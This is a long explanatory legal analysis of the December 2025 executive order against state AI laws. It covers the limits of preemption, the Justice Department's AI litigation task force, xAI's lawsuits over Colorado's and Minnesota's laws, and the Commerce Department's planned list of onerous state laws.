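# The December 2025 Executive Order on State AI Laws

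## What the order says, and whether an executive order can override state law

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on December 11, 2025, to try to stop or roll back state laws on artificial intelligence. It instructs his subordinates to sue states, publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, attach conditions to grants, and prepare federal rules and legislation that could override state laws. The order alone does not preempt state law (displace it with valid federal law), so every state AI law in force the day before the signing was still in force the day after.

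Much of the early coverage missed this. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized major outlets for headlines saying that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws.

Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI statute, and states have passed their own AI laws instead. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026), legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and 38 states adopted some. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counted more than 149 key AI laws in at least 40 states since 2019. Both Republican and Democratic governments passed these laws, which cover matters such as health care and hiring.

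### From the failed moratorium to the signed order

Supporters of preemption went to Congress first. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget reconciliation bill; the House version would have lasted ten years. The Senate drafts softened as they went along. By the end, only states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have put their existing broadband funds at risk, and there was an attempted exception for laws on child online safety. This did not save it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. (Cruz himself voted to strip it once a compromise had collapsed, so the tally probably overstates how settled senators were against preemption as such.)

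Opposition in the states was also bipartisan. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) describes a letter to Congress from more than 280 state lawmakers of both parties, and similar appeals from 36 attorneys general. Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative in South Carolina, agreed with the administration about overregulation but said Washington had no right "to take away my right to protect my constituents".

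The second attempt came in November, when Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Keely Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) that Republicans in Congress were again seeking support for preemption language. A draft executive order leaked around the same time. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart "Onerous" AI State Regulation* says the draft circulated on November 19. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) dates the leak to November 20 and adds that the White House then apparently paused the draft while Congress tried again. Trump signed the order shortly after Congress left preemption out of the annual defense bill.

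The signed order is virtually identical in substance to the leaked draft, according to Charlie Bullock's *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), written for LawAI, a legal research institute. Bullock found a few changes that matter mostly as signals. The draft had attacked by name Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to write and publish safety protocols. It had also dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion" and blamed the state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Of these passages, the signed order kept only the criticism of Colorado's law. Bullock thought the changes lowered the chance of SB 53 becoming a target from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

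Child safety was the main addition. Section 1 now lists the protection of children among the aims of a future national framework, and under section 8, the proposed federal legislation must not preempt state child safety laws. That exemption applies only to the legislative proposal. As Bullock points out, the order does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a state child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

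Bullock is also suspicious of the order's title. A "federal framework" polls better than a ban on state regulation, and advocates of preemption had started using the phrase to mean such a ban.

### Three complaints and six sets of instructions

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, makes three complaints about state regulation in one paragraph. The first is that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The second is that state laws increasingly push companies to "embed ideological bias within models". Trump's example is the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), which he says may force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The third is that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and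 so intrude on interstate commerce.

These complaints have very different legal weight. The complaint about a patchwork is an argument to make to Congress, because a federal system produces 50 different regimes when Congress has not acted, and no court strikes down a state law merely for adding to the variety. The complaint about bias becomes a legal argument only if it rests on a federal rule against deception or on the First Amendment. The complaint that state laws regulate beyond state borders is the only one that already has its own constitutional doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce even where Congress has done nothing.

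The operative instructions are in sections 3 to 8.

| Section | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies onerous state AI laws and laws to refer to the Task Force | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for certain funds under BEAD, the federal broadband grant program, as far as federal law allows | March 11, 2026 |
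| 5(b) | All executive agencies | Determine whether their discretionary grants can carry conditions against enacting or enforcing conflicting AI laws | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal AI disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous laws |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | March 11, 2026 |
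| 8 | The president's AI adviser and science adviser | Recommend legislation that preempts conflicting state AI laws, with some exemptions | None |

Everyone in the second column is a federal official. The order does not instruct governors, state legislatures or AI companies to do anything. Its sections share a very vague standard. A state law becomes a target if it conflicts with section 2, a single sentence about sustaining American AI dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Almost any regulation imposes some burden, so which laws are targeted depends almost entirely on which ones the Commerce Department chooses to list. The FCC's deadline does not start running until Commerce has published its list.

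### When federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, treaties, and "the Laws of the United States" the supreme law of the land. These override any state law that conflicts with them. Whether an executive order can override state law therefore depends on whether it counts as one of those "Laws".

In March 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out the administration's view in an opinion on whether a presidential order could override California rules that were holding up an offshore oil field. The opinion, *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), goes through the standard kinds of preemption. Express preemption applies where Congress states in a statute that it displaces state law. The federal law on medical devices, for instance, bars states from setting requirements for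 a device that differ from the federal ones. Conflict preemption applies where state and federal law actually conflict, even if the statute has no such clause. The Supreme Court found such a conflict where state law required a drug company to strengthen a warning label that federal law forbade it to change. Courts also recognize a looser version, in which the state law only obstructs the purposes of the federal one. Field preemption applies where federal regulation of a subject is so comprehensive that it leaves the states no room to regulate.

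Every form of preemption depends on a federal law, and there is very little federal law on AI. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so there is no general preemption clause to enforce and no federal scheme that could plausibly fill the field. That leaves the possibility that an older federal law, written for another purpose, conflicts with a particular state requirement. Sections 6 and 7 of the order are attempts to find or create such a conflict.

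Agencies can supply the missing federal law, but only if Congress has given them the power to do so. A regulation that an agency issues under a statute has the force of law and can preempt state law just as the statute can. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone to override a state's legislation, until Congress confers it.

Lawyers disagree about how clearly Congress must authorize an agency to preempt state law. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that Congress need not mention preemption, because a grant of regulatory power is enough, and that courts should read the statute with no presumption for or against preemption. The Harvard Law Review's blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* stresses that courts have often required a clear statement from Congress before letting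 an agency regulate in areas traditionally left to the states. This disagreement could decide a close case about the FCC or the FTC, but it does not help the order itself, because both views require some grant of power.

### What a president can do alone

The starting point is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman had no power to order the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. Presidential authority, the Court wrote, must come "either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which later courts have followed more than the majority opinion, sorts presidential action by its relation to Congress. The president's power is greatest when he acts with congressional authorization, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest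 when he acts against the will of Congress, because he can then rely only on powers that are his alone.

Order 14365 raises no great difficulty under *Youngstown* because it instructs federal officials, and a president may tell the Attorney General which lawsuits to look for. An order that tried to void state AI laws outright would be different. Order 14365 opens with the usual general appeal to the Constitution and laws of the United States, and the few statutes it cites concern telecommunications policy, broadband grants and deceptive trade practices. None of them gives the president authority over AI regulation. Congress had also just declined, twice, to preempt the states. The *Youngstown* majority counted it against Truman that Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947, and a state's lawyers would surely use the 99–1 vote the same way. The vote would help them but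 would not be decisive, since a failed proposal is not a law and courts differ in how much weight they give one.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is closer still, because it involved a president who tried to change what a state had to do. The International Court of Justice had found that the United States violated the treaty rights of 51 Mexican nationals whom American states had convicted without telling them that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the judgment. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that the treaties did not operate as domestic law without legislation from Congress, and that the president could not make them do so by memorandum. A preference for light regulation of a domestic industry is a much weaker basis for overriding state law than Bush had, since he was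 acting on a binding international obligation in foreign affairs, where presidential power is broadest.

A simpler reason a statement of policy cannot preempt state law is that it contains nothing for state law to conflict with. A developer that complies with Colorado's law breaks no duty under Order 14365, because the order places no duties on developers. The order also gives developers no right to be free of Colorado's law, and Section 9(c) disclaims creating any right enforceable against the federal government.

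Executive orders can still preempt state law in some cases. The best example is *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974). A postal union in Richmond, Virginia, had printed a "List of Scabs" in its newsletter, and three letter carriers on the list won libel judgments totalling $165,000 under state law. The Supreme Court threw out the judgments. The relevant federal law was an executive order on labor relations in the federal workforce, and the Court held that such an order may create rights that prevail over inconsistent state law. The case is limited by the Court's reasons, which were that the president was managing the government's own employees and that a statute expressly let him make rules for their conduct. Neither reason applies to a private company that trains AI models.

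*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) looks more promising for the administration. California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs. The Court held 5–4 that the law was preempted because it interfered with the foreign policy behind executive agreements President Clinton had made with Germany and other countries to settle such claims. The Senate had never ratified the agreements, and they contained no preemption clause. Order 14365 describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and an advocate might argue that a state law that slows American developers interferes with that race.

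The argument probably fails. *Garamendi* involved actual agreements with foreign governments, in an area where presidents had long used such agreements to settle private claims, and *Medellín* later confined the principle to roughly that area. Order 14365 is not based on any foreign agreement. If international competition were enough on its own, a president could set aside state rules for banks, farms or steel mills by the same reasoning.

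In March 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a presidential order under the Defense Production Act can preempt state law because Congress delegated the power to issue it. The Act lets the president direct companies to prioritize contracts and allocate resources for national defense, and it shields companies from liability for obeying. Beveridge & Diamond's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* interprets the opinion as applying well beyond the California oil dispute. The opinion could conceivably apply to AI, because the Act's definition of services covers work on "a critical technology item". But that would take a new order requiring particular companies to do particular things that a state law forbids, and Order 14365 does not mention the Act.

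### Why Washington cannot simply forbid states to legislate

Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, neither Congress nor the president may order states to pass, keep, repeal or administer laws. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to state and local officers, striking down a Brady Act requirement that local police chiefs and sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers.

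*Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the case that matters most for AI, extended the rule to prohibitions. A 1992 federal statute barred states from authorizing sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to legalize. The federal side argued that commandeering means forcing a state to act, whereas this statute only told states what they could not do. The Court rejected that distinction. According to Justia's summary of the case, the provision "issues a direct order to the state legislature", which Congress may not do.

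The federal side also argued that the betting statute was ordinary preemption, and the Court answered with a test. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* explains that Congress can preempt state law only when it regulates private actors. A statute's wording alone does not determine whether it passes. The medical device statute reads like an order to states, but its effect is to give manufacturers a federal right to sell under federal requirements only. The betting statute's limits on state laws gave private parties no rights and put no duties on them.

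An executive order that said only that no state shall regulate artificial intelligence would fail because the president lacks the power to impose such a ban and because the command is addressed to states. The same ban enacted by Congress would be a harder case. Defenders could argue that it gives AI developers a federal right to build and sell free of state interference, much as a 1978 statute freed airlines from state control of fares, and *Murphy* treated the airline statute as valid preemption. Opponents could argue that a ban on state lawmaking, with no federal rules for anyone to follow, has the same defect as the sports betting statute. The 2025 moratorium would have tested this question if it had passed as a flat prohibition. It would be safer for Congress to write rules for developers and bar states from adding to them, but Congress would have to agree on what the rules should be.

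Order 14365 avoids the problem by giving states no commands. Under section 5(b), an agency might ask a state for a binding promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives a grant. That promise would be a condition on funding, and the Spending Clause and the statutes governing each grant limit such conditions.

### What lawyers concluded and what the administration claims

There is hardly any dispute that the order cannot itself override state law. Bullock writes that it "does not, and could not" preempt any state AI law. Crowell & Moring told clients that it lacks the force of law and is not self-executing. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, Gibson Dunn also doubted that the agencies would find a legal basis for broad preemption, and advised businesses to keep complying with state law. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, who thinks preemption belongs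 in Congress and welcomed the administration's later turn to lawmakers, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026 that Congress is "the only branch with the authority for broad preemption". The Brennan Center adds that the order gives the Justice Department no new power to sue, so the Task Force must base its suits on the Constitution or existing federal law.

The administration's public claims have gone further than its legal text. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, suggested that the federal government may override state AI laws under its authority over interstate commerce. The Regulatory Review reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replied that states are allowed to regulate interstate commerce and "do it all the time". Sacks's argument conflates the powers of Congress and the executive branch. The power to regulate interstate commerce belongs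 to Congress, which can use it to preempt state AI laws. Without Congress, the executive branch can ask a court to find that a particular state law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, but the judge decides.

The order is worded more carefully. Section 9(b) requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and the broadband provision applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These phrases are boilerplate, but they let the government argue in court that the order cannot be unlawful on its face, because it authorizes nothing unlawful. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted a similar argument in 2002, in a case about labor agreements on federally funded construction. The Ninth Circuit rejected one in 2018, when it ruled against Trump's first-term order on sanctuary cities, because that order plainly commanded officials to withhold money and a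 clause requiring them to follow the law could not change that.

Experts at a January 2026 webinar for state legislators expected litigation over Order 14365, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which reviews a year of preemption fights as of November 29, 2026, mentions neither an amendment to the order nor a lawsuit against the order itself. An omission from one news article is weak evidence, but the absence of a lawsuit would fit the way the order works, because a state has little harm to show a judge until an agency withholds its money or the Justice Department sues it.

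## The Justice Department's task force and the Colorado case

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before the order's deadline. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The Attorney General or a designee chairs it, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. The other members come from the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, Associate Attorney General and Solicitor General, the Civil Division, and any other part of the department the Attorney General adds. The task force consults White House advisers about which laws to challenge, and the Commerce Department was to refer laws it had listed as onerous.

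The memo repeats the order's grounds for suit. The Task Force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The last ground covers any other legal theory, and the department needed it for the Colorado case.

### What the United States needs to sue a state

To challenge a state law in court, the federal government needs standing, meaning a concrete injury to its own interests, and a cause of action, meaning a legal basis for the suit. It then has to prove that the law is invalid. To get a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case goes on, it must show that it will probably win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that an injunction is fair and in the public interest.

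Preemption suits usually get past the first two hurdles. When the government sued Arizona over its immigration law, in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2012, it was defending federal statutes that Arizona's law arguably obstructed. There are few federal statutes on AI to defend. For a suit based on the Commerce Clause alone, the department would probably rely on *In re Debs* (1895), which let the government get an injunction against railroad strikers who were obstructing interstate commerce and the mail. Courts have not settled how far *Debs* extends. The Biden administration relied on it in 2021 to sue Texas over an abortion law, but the Supreme Court took the case and then dismissed it without deciding whether the government could sue.

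Suits over individual rights are harder still, because several federal appeals courts have held that the United States cannot sue over violations of other people's Fourteenth Amendment rights unless Congress has authorized it. In 1980 the Third Circuit threw out a federal government suit over police abuse in Philadelphia for that reason.

A company can challenge a state AI law more easily than the federal government can. It has an injury to sue over because it must spend money to comply or risk a penalty. An 1871 civil rights statute lets it sue state officials who violate its constitutional rights, including its right to free speech. Once a company has sued, the government may be able to join. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Attorney General can join an equal protection case about race, sex, religion or national origin by certifying that it is "of general public importance", and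 the government can then seek the same relief as if it had filed the case itself. Andy Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, notes that the department faces greater challenges when it sues alone, and that lawsuits can address only one law at a time.

### The argument from interstate commerce

The order's first ground for suit is the dormant Commerce Clause. Bullock presumes that this refers to an argument published three months earlier by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has a direct financial interest in the result. The firm's essay, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), argues that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. It also argues that states do not take over Congress's role if Congress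 fails to act.

Courts have derived three limits on the states from the Commerce Clause. A state may not discriminate against outside businesses to favor its own, control commerce wholly outside its borders, or burden interstate commerce far more than a law's local benefits justify. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that few AI laws discriminate against outsiders, which leaves them with arguments based on the other two limits.

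The argument about reach is weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have effects in other states. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that the Eighth Circuit still struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices in 2025, because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside Minnesota. But a law that requires a developer to publish a safety protocol does not set the terms of sales in other states.

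The remaining issue is the burden on interstate commerce, and the test for it comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its Arizona melons in the state, although the company already had a packing shed just across the border in California. The company would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant so that its boxes would identify the melons as coming from Arizona. The Supreme Court struck down the order, holding that even a law that does not discriminate is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

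In *Ross*, the Supreme Court nearly ended this test. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was, and producers estimated that compliance would raise their costs by 9.2 percent. The producers lost 5–4, but the five justices in the majority disagreed on why. They divided over whether judges can weigh things as different as animal welfare and money, and over whether the producers had alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

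| Justices | Can judges do the weighing? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Six justices therefore kept *Pike* balancing, and five thought the burden substantial. The producers lost because they needed a yes to both questions from the same five people and got it from four. (Perault and Ramaswamy write that those four would have invalidated California's law. They would only have sent the case back for a lower court to do the weighing.)

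Perault and Ramaswamy's best point is that AI developers have fewer ways to adapt to one state's law than pork producers do. A pork producer could change all its farms, set some aside for California, or stop selling there. A developer cannot easily train one model for New York and another for everyone else, and a company that releases a model openly cannot stop New Yorkers from using it. Pork producers could also pass some of their costs on to customers, whereas many AI products are free. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that small companies suffer most, citing a study of Europe's privacy law which found that profits fell 12 percent at small companies and less than 5 percent at large ones.

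### Applying the test to a transparency law

California's SB 53 is a useful example. It requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report when they release a new model.

The burden is mostly paperwork. Bullock notes that every frontier developer already publishes such safety protocols, so the extra cost is smaller than it looks. A developer cannot divide its model by state, but it does not have to, because a document published in California is available everywhere. The revenue threshold also exempts most of the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz worries about.

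The local benefit is hard to measure. California gets early warning of dangerous incidents, and the public gets written commitments to hold companies to. Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that procedures like these make anyone safer, and they may be right, since there is little evidence either way. But the challenger has to show that the burden is *clearly* excessive, so doubt about the benefit favors the state. SB 53 would very probably survive. Going by the opinions in *Ross*, some justices would find no substantial burden, and others would refuse to weigh the burden against the benefit.

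The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 is a closer case. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Perault and Ramaswamy imagine a developer in Washington State that cannot release an open model anywhere because somebody might deploy it in New York. That burden would be nationwide and unavoidable. But the benefit of keeping a dangerous model off the market is also very large, and a court would need evidence about the particular model to decide. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so a court is unlikely to rule on the June version.

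Bullock thinks accepting the argument would make judges do a legislature's job. Whether safety protocols make people safer is a policy question, and New York's legislature answered it by an overwhelming majority. He cites Justice Gorsuch's opinion in *Ross*, under which such choices usually belong to voters and their legislators. He adds that the Court in *Pike* itself set safety laws apart as an area where courts had long accepted local regulation.

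The best answer to Bullock is that *Pike* balancing has always involved second-guessing legislatures, and that six justices chose to keep it. Defending a law as a safety measure has not always saved it. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double-trailer trucks after going through trial evidence that the doubles were as safe as the trucks Iowa allowed. Deferring to New York's voters also poses a democratic problem when much of the cost falls on people who cannot vote there.

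This answer preserves the doctrine but gives little support to a challenge to SB 53. Iowa's law forced trucks to detour around the state or change their loads, and the trucking company had years of accident data to show that the ban did not improve safety. No AI developer has comparable evidence. Bullock acknowledges that the Task Force could win a Commerce Clause case against some state law, most obviously one that exempted in-state developers from its requirements.

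The order's second ground, preemption by existing federal regulations, is weaker for now because few federal regulations cover AI. Bullock expected "slim pickings", reasoning that if a federal regulation plainly displaced a costly state AI law, the companies paying to comply with that law would already have sued.

### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

The first state law the department challenged was Colorado's SB 24-205, which is also the only one the order criticizes by name. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about things like jobs, housing, loans and education. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the law's requirements. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people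 from algorithmic discrimination, which included unintended unequal effects on protected groups as well as deliberate unequal treatment. Developers had to disclose how they trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried. Businesses using a system had to adopt a risk management program, assess the system's impact, and tell people when it played a part in a decision about them.

The law had little support, even in Colorado. Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it. Phil Weiser, the Democratic attorney general responsible for enforcing it, also had doubts. Legislators could agree only to delay its start to June 30, 2026.

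On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser in federal court. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) counts six constitutional claims. In its main claim, on free speech, xAI argued that building a model is expression and that the law would "force xAI to abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" (complaint quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*). The company also argued that key provisions were too vague and brought claims under the Commerce Clause and the Equal Protection Clause.

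The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. It announced a challenge under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment (Justice Department, 2026), which the order does not mention. It did not take up xAI's Commerce Clause claim, although that claim exactly matched the order's first ground for suit. According to Cooper and colleagues, the department's complaint did not discuss the law's effects on other states.

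The department probably chose an equal protection claim because the 1964 statute gave it a right to join such a case, whereas a Commerce Clause claim would have raised the old questions about *Debs*. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* reports that Todd Blanche, by then Acting Attorney General, certified the case on the day of the filing. The equal protection claim also suited the department politically. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, said that laws like Colorado's make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

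It is not certain that this was the Task Force's work. The press release did not mention the Task Force, and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* reports that the department did not immediately answer when asked. Bondi's memo does not list the Civil Rights Division among the Task Force's members, although it lets the Attorney General add others. Jung nevertheless credits the Task Force with the case.

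### The equal protection claim

The federal complaint made two arguments. The first was that the law compelled discrimination. A developer that must prevent unequal outcomes between racial groups has to know how each group fares and adjust the model accordingly. The law firm Proskauer quotes the complaint as saying that the law therefore "effectively requires" companies to "expressly use demographic characteristics". The Supreme Court has become much more hostile to racial classifications since it ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023, and Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that liability for unequal effects would eventually conflict with equal protection.

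But federal law has imposed the same kind of liability on employers since 1971, and the Supreme Court upheld it for housing in 2015, though with warnings against quotas. Reducing a disparity also doesn't always require classifying applicants by race. A lender could, for example, drop a factor from its model that disadvantages one group and doesn't help predict repayment. If the department's argument succeeded in full, it would endanger a good deal of federal civil rights law as well as Colorado's law.

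The department also argued that an exemption in the law authorized intentional discrimination. Under the exemption, using AI solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as algorithmic discrimination. Colorado could have replied that the Constitution's equal protection rule binds governments and not private companies, and that declining to punish a company is different from telling it to discriminate. The department had a decent precedent in *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), where the Supreme Court struck down a California measure that protected private housing discrimination. But winning on this point might have accomplished little, because a court could have removed the exemption and left every duty in the law in place.

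### A pause that both sides requested

No judge considered these arguments. On the day the department intervened, Weiser and xAI asked the court to suspend the case. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes their motion, in which they said Weiser did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the law until the rules were finished. The stated reason was that legislators were working on amendments.

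Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a revised version of the motion on April 27. His two-page ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), considers whether a pause would be efficient, fair to the parties and good for the public. It does not address free speech, interstate commerce or equal protection. It bars Weiser from enforcing the law, or opening an investigation, over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI had until 28 days after Colorado adopted its final rules to request that injunction.

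Jung describes this as the Task Force winning its first legal challenge and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement". That fairly describes the practical effect, since the order protected every company, not just xAI. But it is legally misleading, because the state had agreed to the pause and the court had not found anything wrong with the statute. Brett Shumate, who heads the department's Civil Division, was more accurate when he boasted that Colorado "immediately caved", in a post that appears in NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law*. Because Colorado gave in rather than losing a ruling, the outcome sets no precedent for other states.

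The lawsuit's role in ending the law is also debatable. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Polis had published a plan in March, before xAI sued, to drop the bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and rely on notices to consumers. Brianna Titone, a state representative who had sponsored the 2024 law, was already predicting a rewrite before the June deadline. The lawsuit surely added pressure, but Colorado was already moving in this direction without it.

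The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, it drops the "high-risk" category and the burdensome governance requirements, and keeps a narrower framework based on notifying consumers. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the original law was gone by mid-July.

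The rewrite of the law did not automatically end the lawsuit. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the rewrite removed many of the disputed provisions, which may make some or all of the claims moot. But Chung's order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, so by its terms Weiser cannot enforce the new law either until the court rules on xAI's motion. It is unclear whether the suit has formally ended.

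### Minnesota and the rest of 2026

The department's next known filing also supported xAI, in its challenge to a Minnesota law on "nudification", the use of AI to turn a photo of a real person into a realistic nude. The law bars companies from letting users make such images, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on free speech grounds in late July, and the law took effect on August 1, 2026.

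On August 18 the department filed a statement of interest, which lets it comment on a case without becoming a party and so without needing standing. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the filing invoked Trump's order and argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate image was broader than the federal one. It would cover, for example, a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The example helps xAI argue that the ban restricts harmless speech, though a state law is not invalid just because it goes further than federal law. The department took no position on whether the court should grant an injunction, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*.

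Minnesota says it passed the law partly to combat child sexual abuse material. Bullock correctly warned that the order's child safety exemption would not restrain the department in court.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that he faulted xAI for waiting almost three months to sue, found no irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order is the closest the department's side has come to a court victory, but Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that it was one sentence long and gave no reasons. There is no way to tell whether the federal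 filing made any difference.

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued any state in its own name over an AI law by early December 2026. In November, it created a separate AI task force. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes its job as coordinating the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is different from challenging state laws.

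## The Commerce Department's list and the threat to state funding

The Justice Department entered the Colorado and Minnesota cases without the list of onerous state laws that the Commerce Department was supposed to publish by March 11, 2026.

Section 4 of the order largely lets Commerce choose which laws to identify, but it requires the evaluation to include two kinds. The first is laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", which is the order's criticism of Colorado. The second is laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Commerce can also identify laws that promote innovation, as Morrison Foerster (2025) points out.

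The disclosure criterion could apply to safety laws such as California's SB 53. Governments can usually require companies to publish plain facts about their products. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Commerce could argue that a compulsory safety framework also makes a company state its views on a contested subject, though the comparison is weak because a safety framework mostly describes what the company itself tests and how it responds. Commerce's opinion on a constitutional question would not bind a judge.

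Lawyers and politicians have guessed at what the list would contain. In March 2026 S&P Global reported predictions that it would include Colorado's law and Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restricts the collection of fingerprints and face scans. In a letter, Republican members of Congress Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy added New York's RAISE Act, arguing that it makes New York a "de facto national regulator". Morrison Foerster could not tell whether the list would include the California and New York laws on companion chatbots.

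A state could go on enforcing a listed law, but other parts of the order rely on the list. Commerce would refer some laws to the Task Force, states with listed laws would lose access to leftover broadband money, other agencies could use the list to set grant conditions, and the FCC's deadline would start to run. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* describes a sequence that starts with the list, but the Colorado case showed that the Justice Department can act without it. The broadband penalty in section 5(a), however, covers only laws that Commerce has listed.

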